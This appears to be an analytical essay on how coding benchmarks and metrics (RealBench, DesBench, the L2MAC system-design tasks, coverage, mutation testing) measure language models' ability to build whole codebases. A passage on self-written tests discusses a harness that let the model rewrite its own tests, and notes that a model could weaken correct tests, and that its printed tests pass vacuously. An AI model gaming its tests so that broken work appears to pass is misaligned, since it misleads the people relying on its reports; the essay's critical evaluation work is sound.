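Li and colleagues write that test pass rates fall from over 40% on the smallest repositories to under 15% on the largest. However, only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 40% on the smallest, and the average pass rate was higher on repositories of 1,000 to 2,000 lines than on those half the size.

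When the models wrote everything at once, scores followed the number of files and the share of independent functions more closely than the number of lines. The repositories of 500 to 1,000 lines had more files than the next larger group, and fewer of their functions could work alone. This fits the idea that connections between parts cause more trouble than length. The evidence is weak, because there were only four size groups of 10 to 20 repositories each, and scores when the models wrote one file at a time do not follow the same order.

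Writing file by file helped most with the largest repositories, where DeepSeek-V3's test pass rate rose from 2.2% to 14.6%. On the smallest, the rate fell from 43.1% to 17.2%. The measured effect of repository size on the model's performance would therefore be very different if a benchmark allowed only one of these methods.

Most of the test failures were not due to missing code. On the largest repositories, GPT-4o produced 92% of the required components when writing all at once, and 81% could run, but it passed only 13.5% of the tests. Li and colleagues quote a HumanEval score of 92.7% for the same model, but the two results differ in many ways besides code length. RealBench uses different tests, covers 20 application areas and takes its tasks from newer code. It also reports the share of tests passed, while HumanEval requires a function to pass all of them.

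Newer models that can run and fix their code do far better on comparable benchmarks such as NL2Repo-Bench, although its projects and specifications differ.

### Separating design from coding

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment without the class diagrams, and the average test pass rate for file-by-file writing fell from 16.3% to 3.6%. The diagrams contain the names that the tests use as well as the design, and a model without them has to guess those names. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the models could code but could not design.

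DesBench makes it possible to see how much this matters. He, Chen and Cao (2026), in *From What to How*, created 30 small Java projects, such as a library system and a car-rental service, with a total of 194 classes and 737 tests. They gave seven models the same requirements with five levels of design detail, and collected ten attempts at each project. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-671B, the strongest of the seven:

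| Given in addition to the requirements | Compiles | Passes all tests | Class names that match | Method names that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 0% | 67% | 37% |
| Method names | 88% | 0% | 73% | 91% |
| Class diagram | 86% | 3% | 98% | 88% |
| Code skeleton | 100% | 54% | 100% | 99% |
| Class diagram and skeleton | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The first row, with a score of zero, is the closest to a system-design prompt. He and colleagues attribute the low scores without a skeleton mainly to tests calling classes and methods that the generated code lacks. Any such mismatch is enough to fail a project. In one case, the tests called "calculateTotalPrice", but the model had named the method "calculateTotalArtworkPrice". The score of zero is therefore almost no evidence of whether the designs were any good.

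When the model was given the class diagram, it had the right names, so a mismatch was a failure to follow instructions. Some departures from the diagram also changed what the program could do. One diagram for a paper-review system let a user be both an author and a reviewer, but a smaller DeepSeek model restructured the classes so that each user could have only one role.

The skeleton removes nearly all of the design work because it already contains the classes, the stored data and the simple methods. The model fills in the main operations, about seven per project. DeepSeek-R1-671B got everything right in 54% of attempts, so almost half failed on coding alone. The difference between 54% and 3% combines the effects of designing, following a design and matching names, and the test scores don't show how much each contributes.

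He and colleagues also tested design without coding by having the models draw class diagrams from the requirements. Two of the researchers compared these with reference diagrams, accepting synonyms. They scored each diagram with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses required items or adds wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-671B scored 0.85 for identifying the right classes, 0.72 for the associations between them and 0.56 for the operations each should perform. In a link shortener, for example, a model with these scores would be better at recognising that the program needs links and users than at deciding which part should check whether a link has expired. A sensible design that differed from the reference would also lose marks, so these figures probably understate the models' ability.

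### The case for function-level benchmarks

Function-level benchmarks avoid many of these problems. The signature fixes the function's name, so a correct function cannot fail because it has the wrong name. When a function fails, a researcher can read its few lines of code alongside the input that broke it. By contrast, Li and colleagues needed two people to score how well a generated repository matched its intended design. One corrected an automatic description of the repository, and the other compared the corrected description with the reference.

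Short tasks are also quick to repeat, so developers can use them to measure small changes. A developer can run HumanEval and find out within minutes whether a new training method has damaged a model's basic coding. If the same model failed to build a chat service, it would take much longer to work out why.

The scores also reflect broader ability when the models differ widely. Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relationship. Across the 24 models in the table by Yu and colleagues, the rank correlation between HumanEval and the harder HumanEval Pro is 0.89, so HumanEval generally gives a good idea of how models will do on HumanEval Pro. Exceptions include the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which came 19th on HumanEval and 9th on HumanEval Pro.

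Among the seven models that scored above 90% on HumanEval, however, the rank correlation is −0.16. Four of the seven had the same HumanEval score, including DeepSeekCoder-V2, the best of the 24 models on HumanEval Pro. At a score of 90%, a test of 164 problems has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that HumanEval could still distinguish between them.

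HumanEval Pro still consists of short functions, and there is less evidence for larger tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on HumanEval than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, but with the rest of the file as context, it solved 19.8% of REPOCOD while each of the others solved about 27%. (The two studies may have used different versions of the models.) GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were 1.2 points apart on HumanEval, but on RealBench, which model did better depended on the size of the repository. When the models generated the whole repository at once, DeepSeek-V3 passed 43.1% of the tests on the smallest repositories and GPT-4o passed 24.3%. On the largest, GPT-4o passed 13.5% and DeepSeek-V3 passed 2.2%.

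ClassEval-Pro seems to point the other way, since its five models ranked in the same order on methods as on whole classes when they wrote each class in one go. But both scores come from the same generated code, and a class can only be correct if its methods are. Separate function-level tasks would be a fairer test of whether function-level scores predict class-level scores. ClassEval found in 2023 that, outside the GPT family, the ranking on single methods did not carry over to classes, even though those models were still far from perfect scores.

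## How a benchmark was built from system-design interview questions

RealBench and DesBench grade generated programs with tests written in advance, so a program can fail just because its names differ from the ones the tests expect. Holt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by listing the features a program must have without specifying its interfaces. They had written L2MAC, a harness for producing long outputs, and knew of no benchmark that asked for a complete codebase, so they made one from system-design questions that companies ask in job interviews.

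The questions came from two study aids for candidates: *System Design Interview*, a book by Alex Xu and Sahn Lam, and the *System Design Primer*, a free collection that Donne Martin publishes on GitHub. Holt and colleagues rewrote the questions to ask for a working, minimal version of the service instead of a design.

### The checklists

The three main tasks are a link shortener, a microblog similar to Twitter and a chat service. Each prompt describes the service briefly and then gives a checklist of required features. The link shortener has 17:

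| Part of the service | Required features |
|---|---|
| Shortening | Accept a long address; check that it is active and legitimate; generate a unique short link; let users choose a custom link |
| Redirection | Send visitors to the original address |
| Analytics | Show statistics for each link; number of clicks; date and time of each click; location of the visitor |
| Accounts | Create an account; see all one's links; edit or delete them; see analytics for all of them |
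| Administration | See every link; delete any link or account; monitor the system's performance |
| Expiry | Let users set a date and time when a link stops working |

The microblog checklist includes posts of up to 280 characters, nested replies, search, notifications and private messages. The chat service checklist includes read receipts, group administrators, status images that expire and a queue for messages written offline.

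An appendix adds three tasks: a recipe-sharing site with 20 features, an event planner with 28, and a personal-finance tracker. Holt and colleagues don't say where these came from. The finance tracker resembles a question about a budgeting service like Mint.com in *System design interview questions with solutions*, an updated version of Martin's primer.

The main measure is Features %, judged by another call to GPT-4. Every feature has the same weight. In the link shortener task, redirecting visitors and recording their location are each worth 5.9 points, although a link shortener that doesn't redirect is useless. In the chat task, end-to-end encryption counts as much as support for emojis, GIFs and stickers.

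Some features can also require very different amounts of work, depending on how they are interpreted. To check that a web address is "active and legitimate", one of the example programs requests the page and confirms that it loads. Another only checks whether the address starts with the usual web prefix. The checklist doesn't specify which check is enough.

### What the original questions ask

ByteByteGo's *Design A URL Shortener*, a chapter on the website of the book's first author, shows how much the rewriting changed. The candidate begins by asking questions and learns that the service must create 100 million links a day, or about 1,160 per second. With ten visits for every new link, it must also handle 11,600 redirects per second. Over ten years it would accumulate 365 billion links, or 36.5 terabytes at 100 bytes each.

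These estimates determine parts of the design. Short codes use 62 characters (digits and upper- and lower-case letters). Six characters give 56.8 billion combinations, which is too few, so the codes need seven, which give 3.5 trillion. The candidate compares two ways to generate the codes. Hashing the long address, which scrambles it into a short string, sometimes gives two addresses the same code, so the service has to check each new code against the database. Numbering the links in order avoids collisions but lets anyone guess the next link.

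For storage, ByteByteGo starts with a table in memory, rejects it as impractical for a real system because memory is limited and expensive, and moves to a database. A cache holds popular links, and a load balancer spreads requests over several servers. If time remains, the candidate can discuss copying the database, splitting it across machines and limiting how many requests one user can make.

Martin's primer (Mintlify hosts a copy) has a similar question about a service that stores pieces of text behind short links. It assumes 10 million new entries a month, or about four per second. ByteByteGo's figure is 290 times higher. Martin expects a single main database to handle the writes at the lower rate, so two services that look almost the same to a user can need different architectures. He also advises candidates to test the system under load, find the bottleneck, fix it and repeat, rather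 than jump to a final design.

The benchmark's link-shortener checklist has no traffic figures, so the model has no basis for such choices. The standard instructions also forbid databases, because the test environment had none, and tell the model to keep its data in an in-memory dictionary. ByteByteGo rejects this approach for real systems. Restarting the program would erase every link, and a second copy behind a load balancer would have a different set of links. Holt and colleagues leave installing databases to future work.

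The rewritten tasks therefore don't test whether a model can estimate traffic, choose a storage system, decide what to cache or plan for a server failure. They also don't test whether it asks good questions, since the checklist already defines the scope. The instructions suggest a web framework, Flask, and the checklist hints at how to divide the program into files. In the two link shorteners that Holt and colleagues print, several files match checklist headings such as accounts, analytics and the administrator's dashboard.

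The benchmark drops the enormous scale of the interview questions and instead requires many product features that they leave out. ByteByteGo assumes that nobody can edit or delete a link, and the primer excludes accounts and custom links. The benchmark's link shortener must support editing, deletion, accounts and custom links. ByteByteGo's chat question covers 50 million daily users who send only text, and it postpones end-to-end encryption. The benchmark's chat service has no stated number of users but must support encryption, images and stickers. The primer's Twitter question, as it appears on Mintlify, concentrates on delivering 500 million posts a day to their authors' followers.

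The task still requires some design judgement. A link shortener can use permanent or temporary redirects. Browsers cache permanent redirects and go straight to the destination next time, which reduces the load on the service but hides repeat clicks from it. Temporary redirects are the better choice here because the checklist includes click counts, but the model has to infer this. Neither printed program sets the redirect type, so both use Flask's default, which is temporary.

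### Code-L2MAC and its competitors

All the systems in the comparison used GPT-4, which could then process 8,192 tokens at once, including its instructions and output. Code-L2MAC, the programming version of L2MAC, is designed to produce codebases larger than that.

GPT-4, instructed to include every feature, first turns the checklist into a plan of at most ten steps. Each step starts a new conversation containing the instruction for that step, a one- or two-sentence summary of the previous step, and the names of all existing files. The model can open, write, run and delete files, and it selects which ones to open mainly by their names. In one run of the chat task, the first step was to set up the web application and a dictionary for user data, with tests for both.

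Every time the model writes a file, the harness runs a syntax checker and all the tests the model has written so far, and passes back any errors. It repeats these checks when the model reports that a step is complete. If a conversation gets too long, the model summarises its progress and restarts the step, up to 30 times.

The simplest competitor was GPT-4 alone, with the same instructions but only one response in which to write the whole program. Three others were methods that had worked well on short pieces of code:

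- CodeT generates three programs, each with tests, and keeps the one that passes the most of its own tests.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its program three times.
- Reflexion has the model start again three times, with notes on what to improve.

AutoGPT was a popular general-purpose agent that could read and write files, as Code-L2MAC can. But it began by condensing the checklist into a name, a role and five one-sentence goals, which lost much of the detail. It also kept only a running summary of its earlier work, so it lost track of which files it had created.

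### The results

Holt and colleagues report averages over ten runs per task. These are the Features % scores:

| System | Link shortener | Microblog | Chat | Recipes | Event planner | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 53.6 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 26.2 |
| CodeT | 52.9 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 11.2 | 21.4 |
| Self-Refine | 47.9 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 26.0 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| Reflexion | 38.8 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
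| AutoGPT | 25.3 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 39.2 | 35.7 | 32.9 |
| Code-L2MAC | 91.6 | 82.4 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 62.0 |

(A second table in the paper gives GPT-4 alone 48.2 on the link shortener and 17.9 on the microblog. Those scores would put it behind CodeT on both tasks, but Code-L2MAC would still be first.)

Code-L2MAC came first on every task, though its results on the chat task varied a lot between runs (95% confidence interval 59.4 ± 25.9 points). The bottom of that range is still three times the score of GPT-4 alone.

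The short context window probably doesn't explain this gap, although it was the reason for building L2MAC. GPT-4 alone wrote about 120 lines per program on the three main tasks, or 1,200 tokens at roughly ten tokens a line, so it had room for far more code. Code-L2MAC could not stop that early because its harness kept returning it to a plan that covered the whole checklist.

Code-L2MAC also called the model many more times, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the plan from that of the extra computation. Self-Refine and Reflexion both gave GPT-4 three rounds of work, and neither beat the single response by more than about five points on any task. Extra rounds without a plan seem to have helped little, though Code-L2MAC was allowed more computation than either method. The summaries between steps mattered less. When Holt and colleagues removed them, the score on the link shortener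 fell only from 91.6 to 89.4.

Code-L2MAC also solved 90.2% of HumanEval. The difference between this score and its 59.4% on the chat task does not show how much harder whole codebases are, because the HumanEval run used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, while the codebase runs used one from June. The scores also measure different things, since HumanEval counts functions that pass hidden tests and Features % counts features that a judge considers complete. The 90.2% also does not show how much the harness helped on HumanEval, because Holt and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier publications, including OpenAI's original report on GPT-4.

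The codebase results are more useful for comparing harnesses. With much the same instructions and the same list of features, GPT-4 implemented 11% of the chat service in a single response and 59.4% inside Code-L2MAC. Nobody could have predicted the size of that difference from a HumanEval score for GPT-4 without a harness.

### Weaknesses of the design

Running each task ten times makes its average more precise, but it doesn't make up for having so few tasks. If the three main tasks were a random sample of interview questions, Code-L2MAC's average of 77.8% would have a 95% margin of error of about 41 points. Adding the other three would reduce the margin to about 14 points. All six tasks are also applications with user accounts, so a system that handles accounts well gains points on every one.

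Holt and colleagues excluded failed runs from the averages. A run failed if AutoGPT produced no code or got stuck in a loop, or if Code-L2MAC needed more than 30 restarts on one step. Someone who wanted a chat service would count such a run as a complete failure. If Code-L2MAC had needed 12 attempts to produce ten chat programs, counting the two failures as zero would lower its score from 59.4 to 49.5.

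The programs are also small. Code-L2MAC's averaged between about 300 and 500 lines, and one variant with a looser limit on the plan reached just over 1,000 on the chat task. A 500-line program is perhaps 5,000 tokens, which would have fitted in GPT-4's context window even in 2023. The specifications alone in NL2Repo-Bench are almost four times as long. The system-design benchmark therefore does little to test whether a current model can keep track of a large program.

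Holt and colleagues tested Code-L2MAC on three existing projects of 87,000 to 166,000 lines, where it made the requested change in 70% to 100% of runs. The changes were small, such as adding a button that deletes all dashboards, and the architecture already existed. These results show that the harness could navigate a large codebase well enough to make a small edit, but not that it could have built one.

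The scores are also three years old, so we can learn little from them about current agents. Code-L2MAC already scored 91.6% on the link shortener in 2023, which leaves little room to separate today's systems on that task. Contamination is also likely, because link shorteners are a common programming exercise, Martin's primer includes a Python solution to its version of the question, and the benchmark's prompts are public.

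### CAASD and other prompt sets

MetaGPT and ChatDev, two other harnesses from the same period, divide the work among copies of a model that play different roles in a software team. Each has its own set of prompts, SoftwareDev for MetaGPT and SRDD for ChatDev. *Experimenting a New Programming Practice with LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two harnesses on a new set called CAASD. It has 72 tasks, including small games and personal websites, which is twelve times as many as the L2MAC benchmark has. Similar open-source programs average about 240 lines, so the tasks are no larger than L2MAC's.

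The two benchmarks differ more in their grading. In the L2MAC benchmark, the model and the judge work from the same checklist. In CAASD, the model gets a short, often vague description, while the graders have a separate list of things a user should be able to do. The graders run the finished program and try each item by hand.

With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, programs from ChatDev passed an average of 32.2% of these checks and programs from MetaGPT passed 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tested their own system, AISD, in which a person corrects the list of requirements before coding starts and then tries out the program, with up to five rounds of changes. Its programs passed 75.2%. Without the person, they passed 24.1%, even counting only the best of five attempts at each task.

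One example is a program that identifies iris flowers from their measurements. The requirements said that the user could view the result, and the first version displayed a number instead of the species name the user expected. The code met the requirement as written, and an automatic check for errors would have found none. When the requirement specified the species name, the system produced the right program.

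Better information therefore explains part of the 51-point gain. But the person also reported errors and asked for repairs, and the comparison doesn't show how much each kind of help contributed. A benchmark with vague prompts has the same problem, because a low score can mean the model codes badly or guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

### How to build a better set

The published interview questions are still a good starting point if the set is larger and more varied. The list in *System design interview questions with solutions* also includes a web crawler and a storage system for a search engine, which have little to do with user accounts. If scores varied between tasks as much as Code-L2MAC's did, 30 tasks would give a margin of error of about five points. Because solutions to the standard questions are widely available, each task should also have a few unusual rules. For example,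 a link might stop working after a set number of clicks, or a group chat might require two administrators to approve a new member.

The designer next writes down the answers an interviewer would give about traffic, storage and scope. If the benchmark tests only building, the prompt can include all of them. To test whether the model asks the right questions, the designer can withhold some answers and supply them only on request, using a fixed script so that every model gets the same information.

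The traffic figures should be low enough for a test machine to reproduce. The primer's text-sharing service, with 40 reads and four writes per second, is practical, whereas ByteByteGo's 11,600 redirects per second would need much more equipment. The model also needs access to a real database. Graders can then restart the link shortener and check that old links still work, or run two copies and check that a link created through one works through the other. A program that keeps its links in an in-memory dictionary fails both checks, so they would test some of the design skills that the L2MAC benchmark dropped.

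Each feature should then be rewritten as an action with a visible result. For example, "Check that the address is active" could become "refuse an address whose page returns an error". Features that combine several requirements should be split, and essential features should carry more weight, so that a link shortener that never redirects cannot score well just because its dashboard works.

To test programs automatically, the designer also has to specify their outer interface. ByteByteGo's basic design needs only two kinds of request, one that turns a long address into a short link and one that follows it. Specifying the format of these two requests lets the same test work on any program, while the model still chooses the files, functions and storage. Accounts, analytics and the other features on the checklist would each need a few more specified requests.

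Before releasing a task, the designer should have two programmers build it independently from the same prompt. If a check rejects a correct program because of a design choice the prompt left open, the check is wrong, as happened with many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. It also helps to run the checks on a deliberately broken version, to find any that still pass when the feature they are meant to test is missing.

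The evaluator can then run every system several times on each task, with the same limits on time and money, and score a run that ends without a program as zero. Running the same model in a very simple harness, with the same budget, would show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

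## What line counts, syntax errors and self-written tests measure

Besides Features %, Holt and colleagues counted a program's lines of code, the errors a code checker finds in it, and how many of the model's own tests pass. For the three extra tasks, they also reported coverage, the share of the code that those tests run. Ordinary software can easily compute these metrics for any program, whatever names and interfaces the model has chosen. They avoid the difficulty that hidden tests have with open designs, but only because none of them compares the program with what the user asked for.

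### Lines of code

Holt and colleagues define line count only as the number of lines generated, without saying whether blank lines, comments and tests are included. They don't present longer programs as better, and line count is the only metric in their results table without an arrow showing whether a high or low value is good. They do use length as evidence that Code-L2MAC can produce a large codebase, and they ran the chat task with looser limits to show this.

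| | Code-L2MAC | Version with looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 374 | 1,030 |
| Features % | 59.4 | 53.3 |
| Errors found by the checker | 0 | 0.333 |
| Self-written tests passed | 18.8 | 5.67 |

The chat checklist has 19 features, so the standard version wrote about 33 lines for each feature it completed and the larger version about 102. The larger version wrote nearly three times as much code with no visible gain in features, but the margins of error on Features % (26 and 19 points) are too wide to say that the longer programs were worse. The larger version also seems to have had fewer runs than the ten the paper reports. Its average of 0.333 errors is impossible with ten runs, but three runs with 0, 0 and 1 errors would produce exactly the average and margin in the table.

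On the link shortener, AutoGPT wrote 136 lines of code, more than any system except Code-L2MAC, but had the lowest Features %, at 25.3. A very low line count is more informative than a high one. AutoGPT's event planners averaged 24 lines for a list of 28 features, too few for a working program.

Software engineers objected to line counts long before language models existed, mainly when managers used them to measure programmers' productivity. The same function can be short or long. HumanEval's problem of adding the odd numbers at even positions can be solved in one line, or in five or six with a loop and a running total. The count also depends on the programming language and formatting.

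A bigger objection to line counts is that good work often makes a program shorter. If four files contain the same block of code, a programmer can move it into one shared function, so that a later fix needs only one change. Measured by line count, that programmer's output is negative. Somebody has to read, test and maintain every line, so length is closer to a burden than to an output. Agents' code can also become more redundant over repeated changes, which raises the line count without adding working features.

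### Syntax errors

Holt and colleagues counted errors with Pylint, a program that reads Python code without running it, and switched off every category of message except errors. This category includes syntax errors such as missing brackets, but also undefined names and function calls with the wrong number of inputs.

A Pylint error count above zero is usually a bad sign, because Python cannot load a file with a syntax error. The size of the count is harder to interpret. One missing bracket stops Pylint from checking the rest of the file, so a badly broken file may count as a single error, while one undefined name used ten times counts as ten.

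An error count of zero is little evidence that a program works. AutoGPT averaged zero errors on the link shortener. The paper's example of its code defines classes for links, users, administrators and click statistics, but most of their methods contain only "pass", Python's instruction to do nothing. Pylint reports no errors because empty methods are valid Python. The method that checks whether an address is valid is also empty. It returns nothing, which Python treats as false, so the program rejects every address.

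The paper prints a second link shortener attributed to AutoGPT, and this one has working code for creating links. However, it appears to store the expiry date as the text the user sent, or as nothing if the user sent none, and to compare that value with the current time when somebody follows the link. Python cannot compare the two, so every redirect would crash. Pylint would probably miss the fault because the stored value's type is known only when the program runs.

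Short programs also have fewer places for errors. The 24-line event planners averaged zero, and an empty folder would do equally well.

Code-L2MAC averaged zero syntax errors on all six tasks. Its harness returned syntax errors to the model for repair, so the final count mostly confirms that this loop worked. Any current coding agent that runs its own code can do the same, so the metric barely distinguishes between them. ClassEval-Pro found that by 2026 syntax was a minor problem even for models that could not run their code.

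### Tests the model writes for itself

Holt and colleagues told every system to write unit tests and reported how many passed. This count depends on both how many tests the system wrote and how often they pass. A program that passes 10 of its 20 tests scores 10, while one that passes all five of its tests scores only 5, even though it may work better.

The number of passing tests can also change while the program stays much the same. When Holt and colleagues removed the summaries that Code-L2MAC passes from one step to the next, the average on the link shortener fell from 14 to 8.2, but Features % hardly changed.

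The pass rate is also hard to interpret, because the model could change the tests. An appendix lists failed tests as well as passes. Code-L2MAC had no failures on the link shortener or the chat service, and on the microblog it averaged 0.8 failures and 18.3 passes, a rate of about 96%. Its harness was built to produce a high pass rate. It sent failing tests back for repair and instructed the model to "feel free to overwrite and change the tests when they are incorrect". The final pass rate therefore doesn't show whether the model removed a failure by fixing the program or by changing the test.

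Letting a model change its own tests is reasonable because models sometimes write wrong tests, and a model that could not change them would have to break correct code to pass them. But a model can also weaken a correct test, and an evaluator would have to compare successive versions of the test files to find out how often that happened.

The published numbers have a further problem. The paper's main table and its appendix disagree about which tests passed:

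| | Link shortener | Microblog | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, passed (main table) | 3.3 | 3 | 3.08 |
| AutoGPT, failed (appendix) | 3.3 | 3 | 3.08 |
| AutoGPT, passed (appendix) | 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4 alone, passed (main table) | 2.56 | 0.818 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 alone, failed (appendix) | 2.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 alone, passed (appendix) | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.7 |

AutoGPT's three figures for passed tests in the main table appear in the appendix as its figures for failed tests, with the same margins of error. The same is true of GPT-4's figure for the chat task. One of the tables probably has the wrong label or column, but the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy. On every task, AutoGPT passed more of its own tests than GPT-4 alone according to the main table but fewer according to the appendix, so their ranking depends on which table is right. Code-L2MAC's figures match in both tables,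 so its lead is not in doubt.

### Coverage

To measure coverage, software records which lines run during the tests and divides their number by the number of lines that could have run. Holt and colleagues interpret high coverage as a lower chance of undetected bugs. These are their results for the recipe-sharing site:

| System | Coverage | Features % | Lines of code | Self-written tests passed |
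|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 97.5% | 21.6 | 107 | 3.15 |
| Code-L2MAC | 94.2% | 82.0 | 497 | 24.6 |
| AutoGPT | 9.8% | 39.2 | 106 | 1.3 |

GPT-4 alone implements about a quarter of the features but has higher coverage than Code-L2MAC. Coverage is calculated only from code that exists, so a missing feature doesn't lower it. Leaving out a feature that would have been hard to test can even raise it. Coverage.py, the tool used in this experiment, also counts test files unless the user excludes them. Nearly every line of a test file runs, so including these files would inflate coverage, especially for small programs.

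High coverage doesn't mean that the tests checked the results. A test can run every line of a function and check only that it returned something. Low coverage is more useful as a warning, because it shows how much code the tests never ran. AutoGPT's tests covered only 9.8% of its code.

### Inside one generated link shortener

The Code-L2MAC link shortener that Holt and colleagues print in full has at least 21 tests. Twelve cover the program's routes, the addresses at which a web application answers requests, with one test per route. The program does not work, although it presumably passes all its tests, since Code-L2MAC had no failing tests on this task.

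The test for editing a link sends a request to replace an address in a user's list and checks that the response has status 200, the web's code for success. The user's list is empty, so the edit fails and the program returns a message that the address does not exist. Flask gives that message status 200 too, because the program doesn't set a different status, so the test would pass even if editing never worked.

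The only test of the redirect route requests a link that doesn't exist and checks for a "not found" response. No test requests a working link, although redirecting working links is the main purpose of the service.

Expired links show how two files can pass their tests and still fail together. When a link has expired, the file that stores links returns an error message instead of the address, and a unit test confirms this. The redirect route treats any text it receives as an address, so it counts a click and redirects the visitor to "Error: This URL has expired".

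The administrator's part of the program keeps its own lists of links and users, which start empty and aren't connected to the real ones. Its tests pass because they insert a made-up user or link before viewing or deleting it. A real administrator would see an empty list no matter how many links the service held.

User accounts have a similar fault. Only the tests add links to an account, and they do it by writing directly into the account's data. The editing test adds a plain address, while the analytics test adds a record with click counts, because the two methods require different formats. The program also gives every click the location "mocked_location", and the unit test checks for exactly that string.

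The most serious fault is that none of the twelve routes calls the function that creates short links, so visitors cannot shorten an address. This is easy to miss because the function exists and has its own unit tests.

The automatic metrics would catch almost none of this. Pylint would report nothing because every line is valid. A coverage report would flag the two lines in the redirect route that count the click and send the visitor on, because no test runs them. It would show the edit route as fully tested, and it cannot detect a missing route.

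Another Code-L2MAC link shortener in the paper, from a different run, contains a test that deletes the link "abc123" and then checks that the program cannot find it. No test had created that link, so the check would pass even if deletion did nothing. Two programs are too few to show how common such tests were, but the authors chose one of them to illustrate the quality of Code-L2MAC's output.

### Mutation score

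Mutation testing measures whether tests can detect faults. The evaluator makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

In Code-L2MAC's link shortener, a mutant whose redirect route always returned "not found" would pass the tests, because the only test of that route checks for that response. A mutant whose edit route returned a blank page would also pass. The tests would catch a mutant that stored every link under the wrong code, because one unit test creates a link and looks it up again.

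Like coverage, mutating the model's own program cannot show that the tests miss a feature the model never wrote, because there is no code for that feature to mutate. To find out whether the tests cover everything the user asked for, the evaluator needs a specification and a separate, complete program that satisfies it.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides both for 165 open-source command-line programs. The median program has 7,008 lines, about 19 times as many as Code-L2MAC's chat service. A coding agent must write a complete test suite from only a written specification, which has a median length of 5,635 words. This resembles the start of a whole-codebase build, when no working program exists yet. The tests give the program inputs and check its outputs, so they can run on any version of it, however its files and functions are named.

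For each section of a specification, coding agents altered the original program to break individual requirements. Another round of changes narrowed each fault so that as few unrelated tests as possible would detect it. This produced an average of 74 faulty versions, or mutants, per program. Of these mutants, 73% fail exactly one test in their program's reference test suite.

A test that always fails would kill every mutant, so Egashira and colleagues discarded tests that fail on the original program before calculating the mutation score. The suite's validity is the share of tests that remain. They also had each agent write the program from the same specification and ran the reference tests on it.

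| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

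Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". On average the agents' programs passed 82% of the reference tests, but even the best agent's test suites missed almost half of the mutants.

The low scores were mainly due to what the test suites left out, not to unclear specifications. When GPT-5.6 Sol also had the original program to experiment with, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer. More reasoning time raised Sol's score from 31.3% on the lowest setting to 46.5% on the highest, at about five times the cost.

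One program in the benchmark, ast-grep, searches code for patterns and should accept several files at once. One mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus had written a test with two files, which caught it, but Sol's tests used one file at a time and missed it. Another mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus's test of this script checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the mutant survived. A test that checks only for status 200 after an edit has the same weakness.

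Having a second model write more tests would help only a little. When Egashira and colleagues combined the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini, the share of mutants killed rose from 54% for Opus alone to 59%.

### How far the mutation scores can be trusted

A mutation score depends heavily on which mutants are used. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made faults that very few tests detect, and they caution that real faults may be distributed differently. An ordinary build also produces faults that crash the program at startup, which almost any test would catch. An agent's test suite would therefore probably detect more than 55% of the faults in the agent's own code.

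The reference suites kill every mutant because the benchmark excludes any mutant that its intended test fails to kill, so their perfect score doesn't show what a good tester could achieve. There is also no human score for comparison, because no people tried the task.

The gap between 92% and 55% also exaggerates the difference between building and testing. A program gets credit for every common behaviour it handles correctly, but a test suite catches a narrow fault only if it includes the particular input that exposes it, so a careful programmer might well show a similar gap.

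However, the specifications made the task easier than usual. An agent derived them from the reference tests and then refined them until few test failures were due to unclear wording. On 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the benchmark's specifications and 4% with the developers' own documents. A system-design prompt with a checklist of 17 short features gives a tester even less information.

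The mutation score also gives a rough idea of how weak testing might affect a long build. In the earlier example of 200 steps at 99% each, repairing 80% of errors raised the completion rate to about 67%. Repairing only 55% would give a completion rate of about 41%. Real builds should do better, because crashes and error messages reveal many faults without a test.

### Comparisons with tests written by people

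Studies that compare agents' tests with human ones are more favourable to the agents. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), two of the three agents killed more mutants than the human test suites did:

| | Claude | Cursor | Codex | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Line coverage | 90.5% | 87.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Average number of tests | 503 | 210 | 58 | 752 |
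| Mutants killed per test | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 3.43 |
| Vacuous tests | 13.8% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

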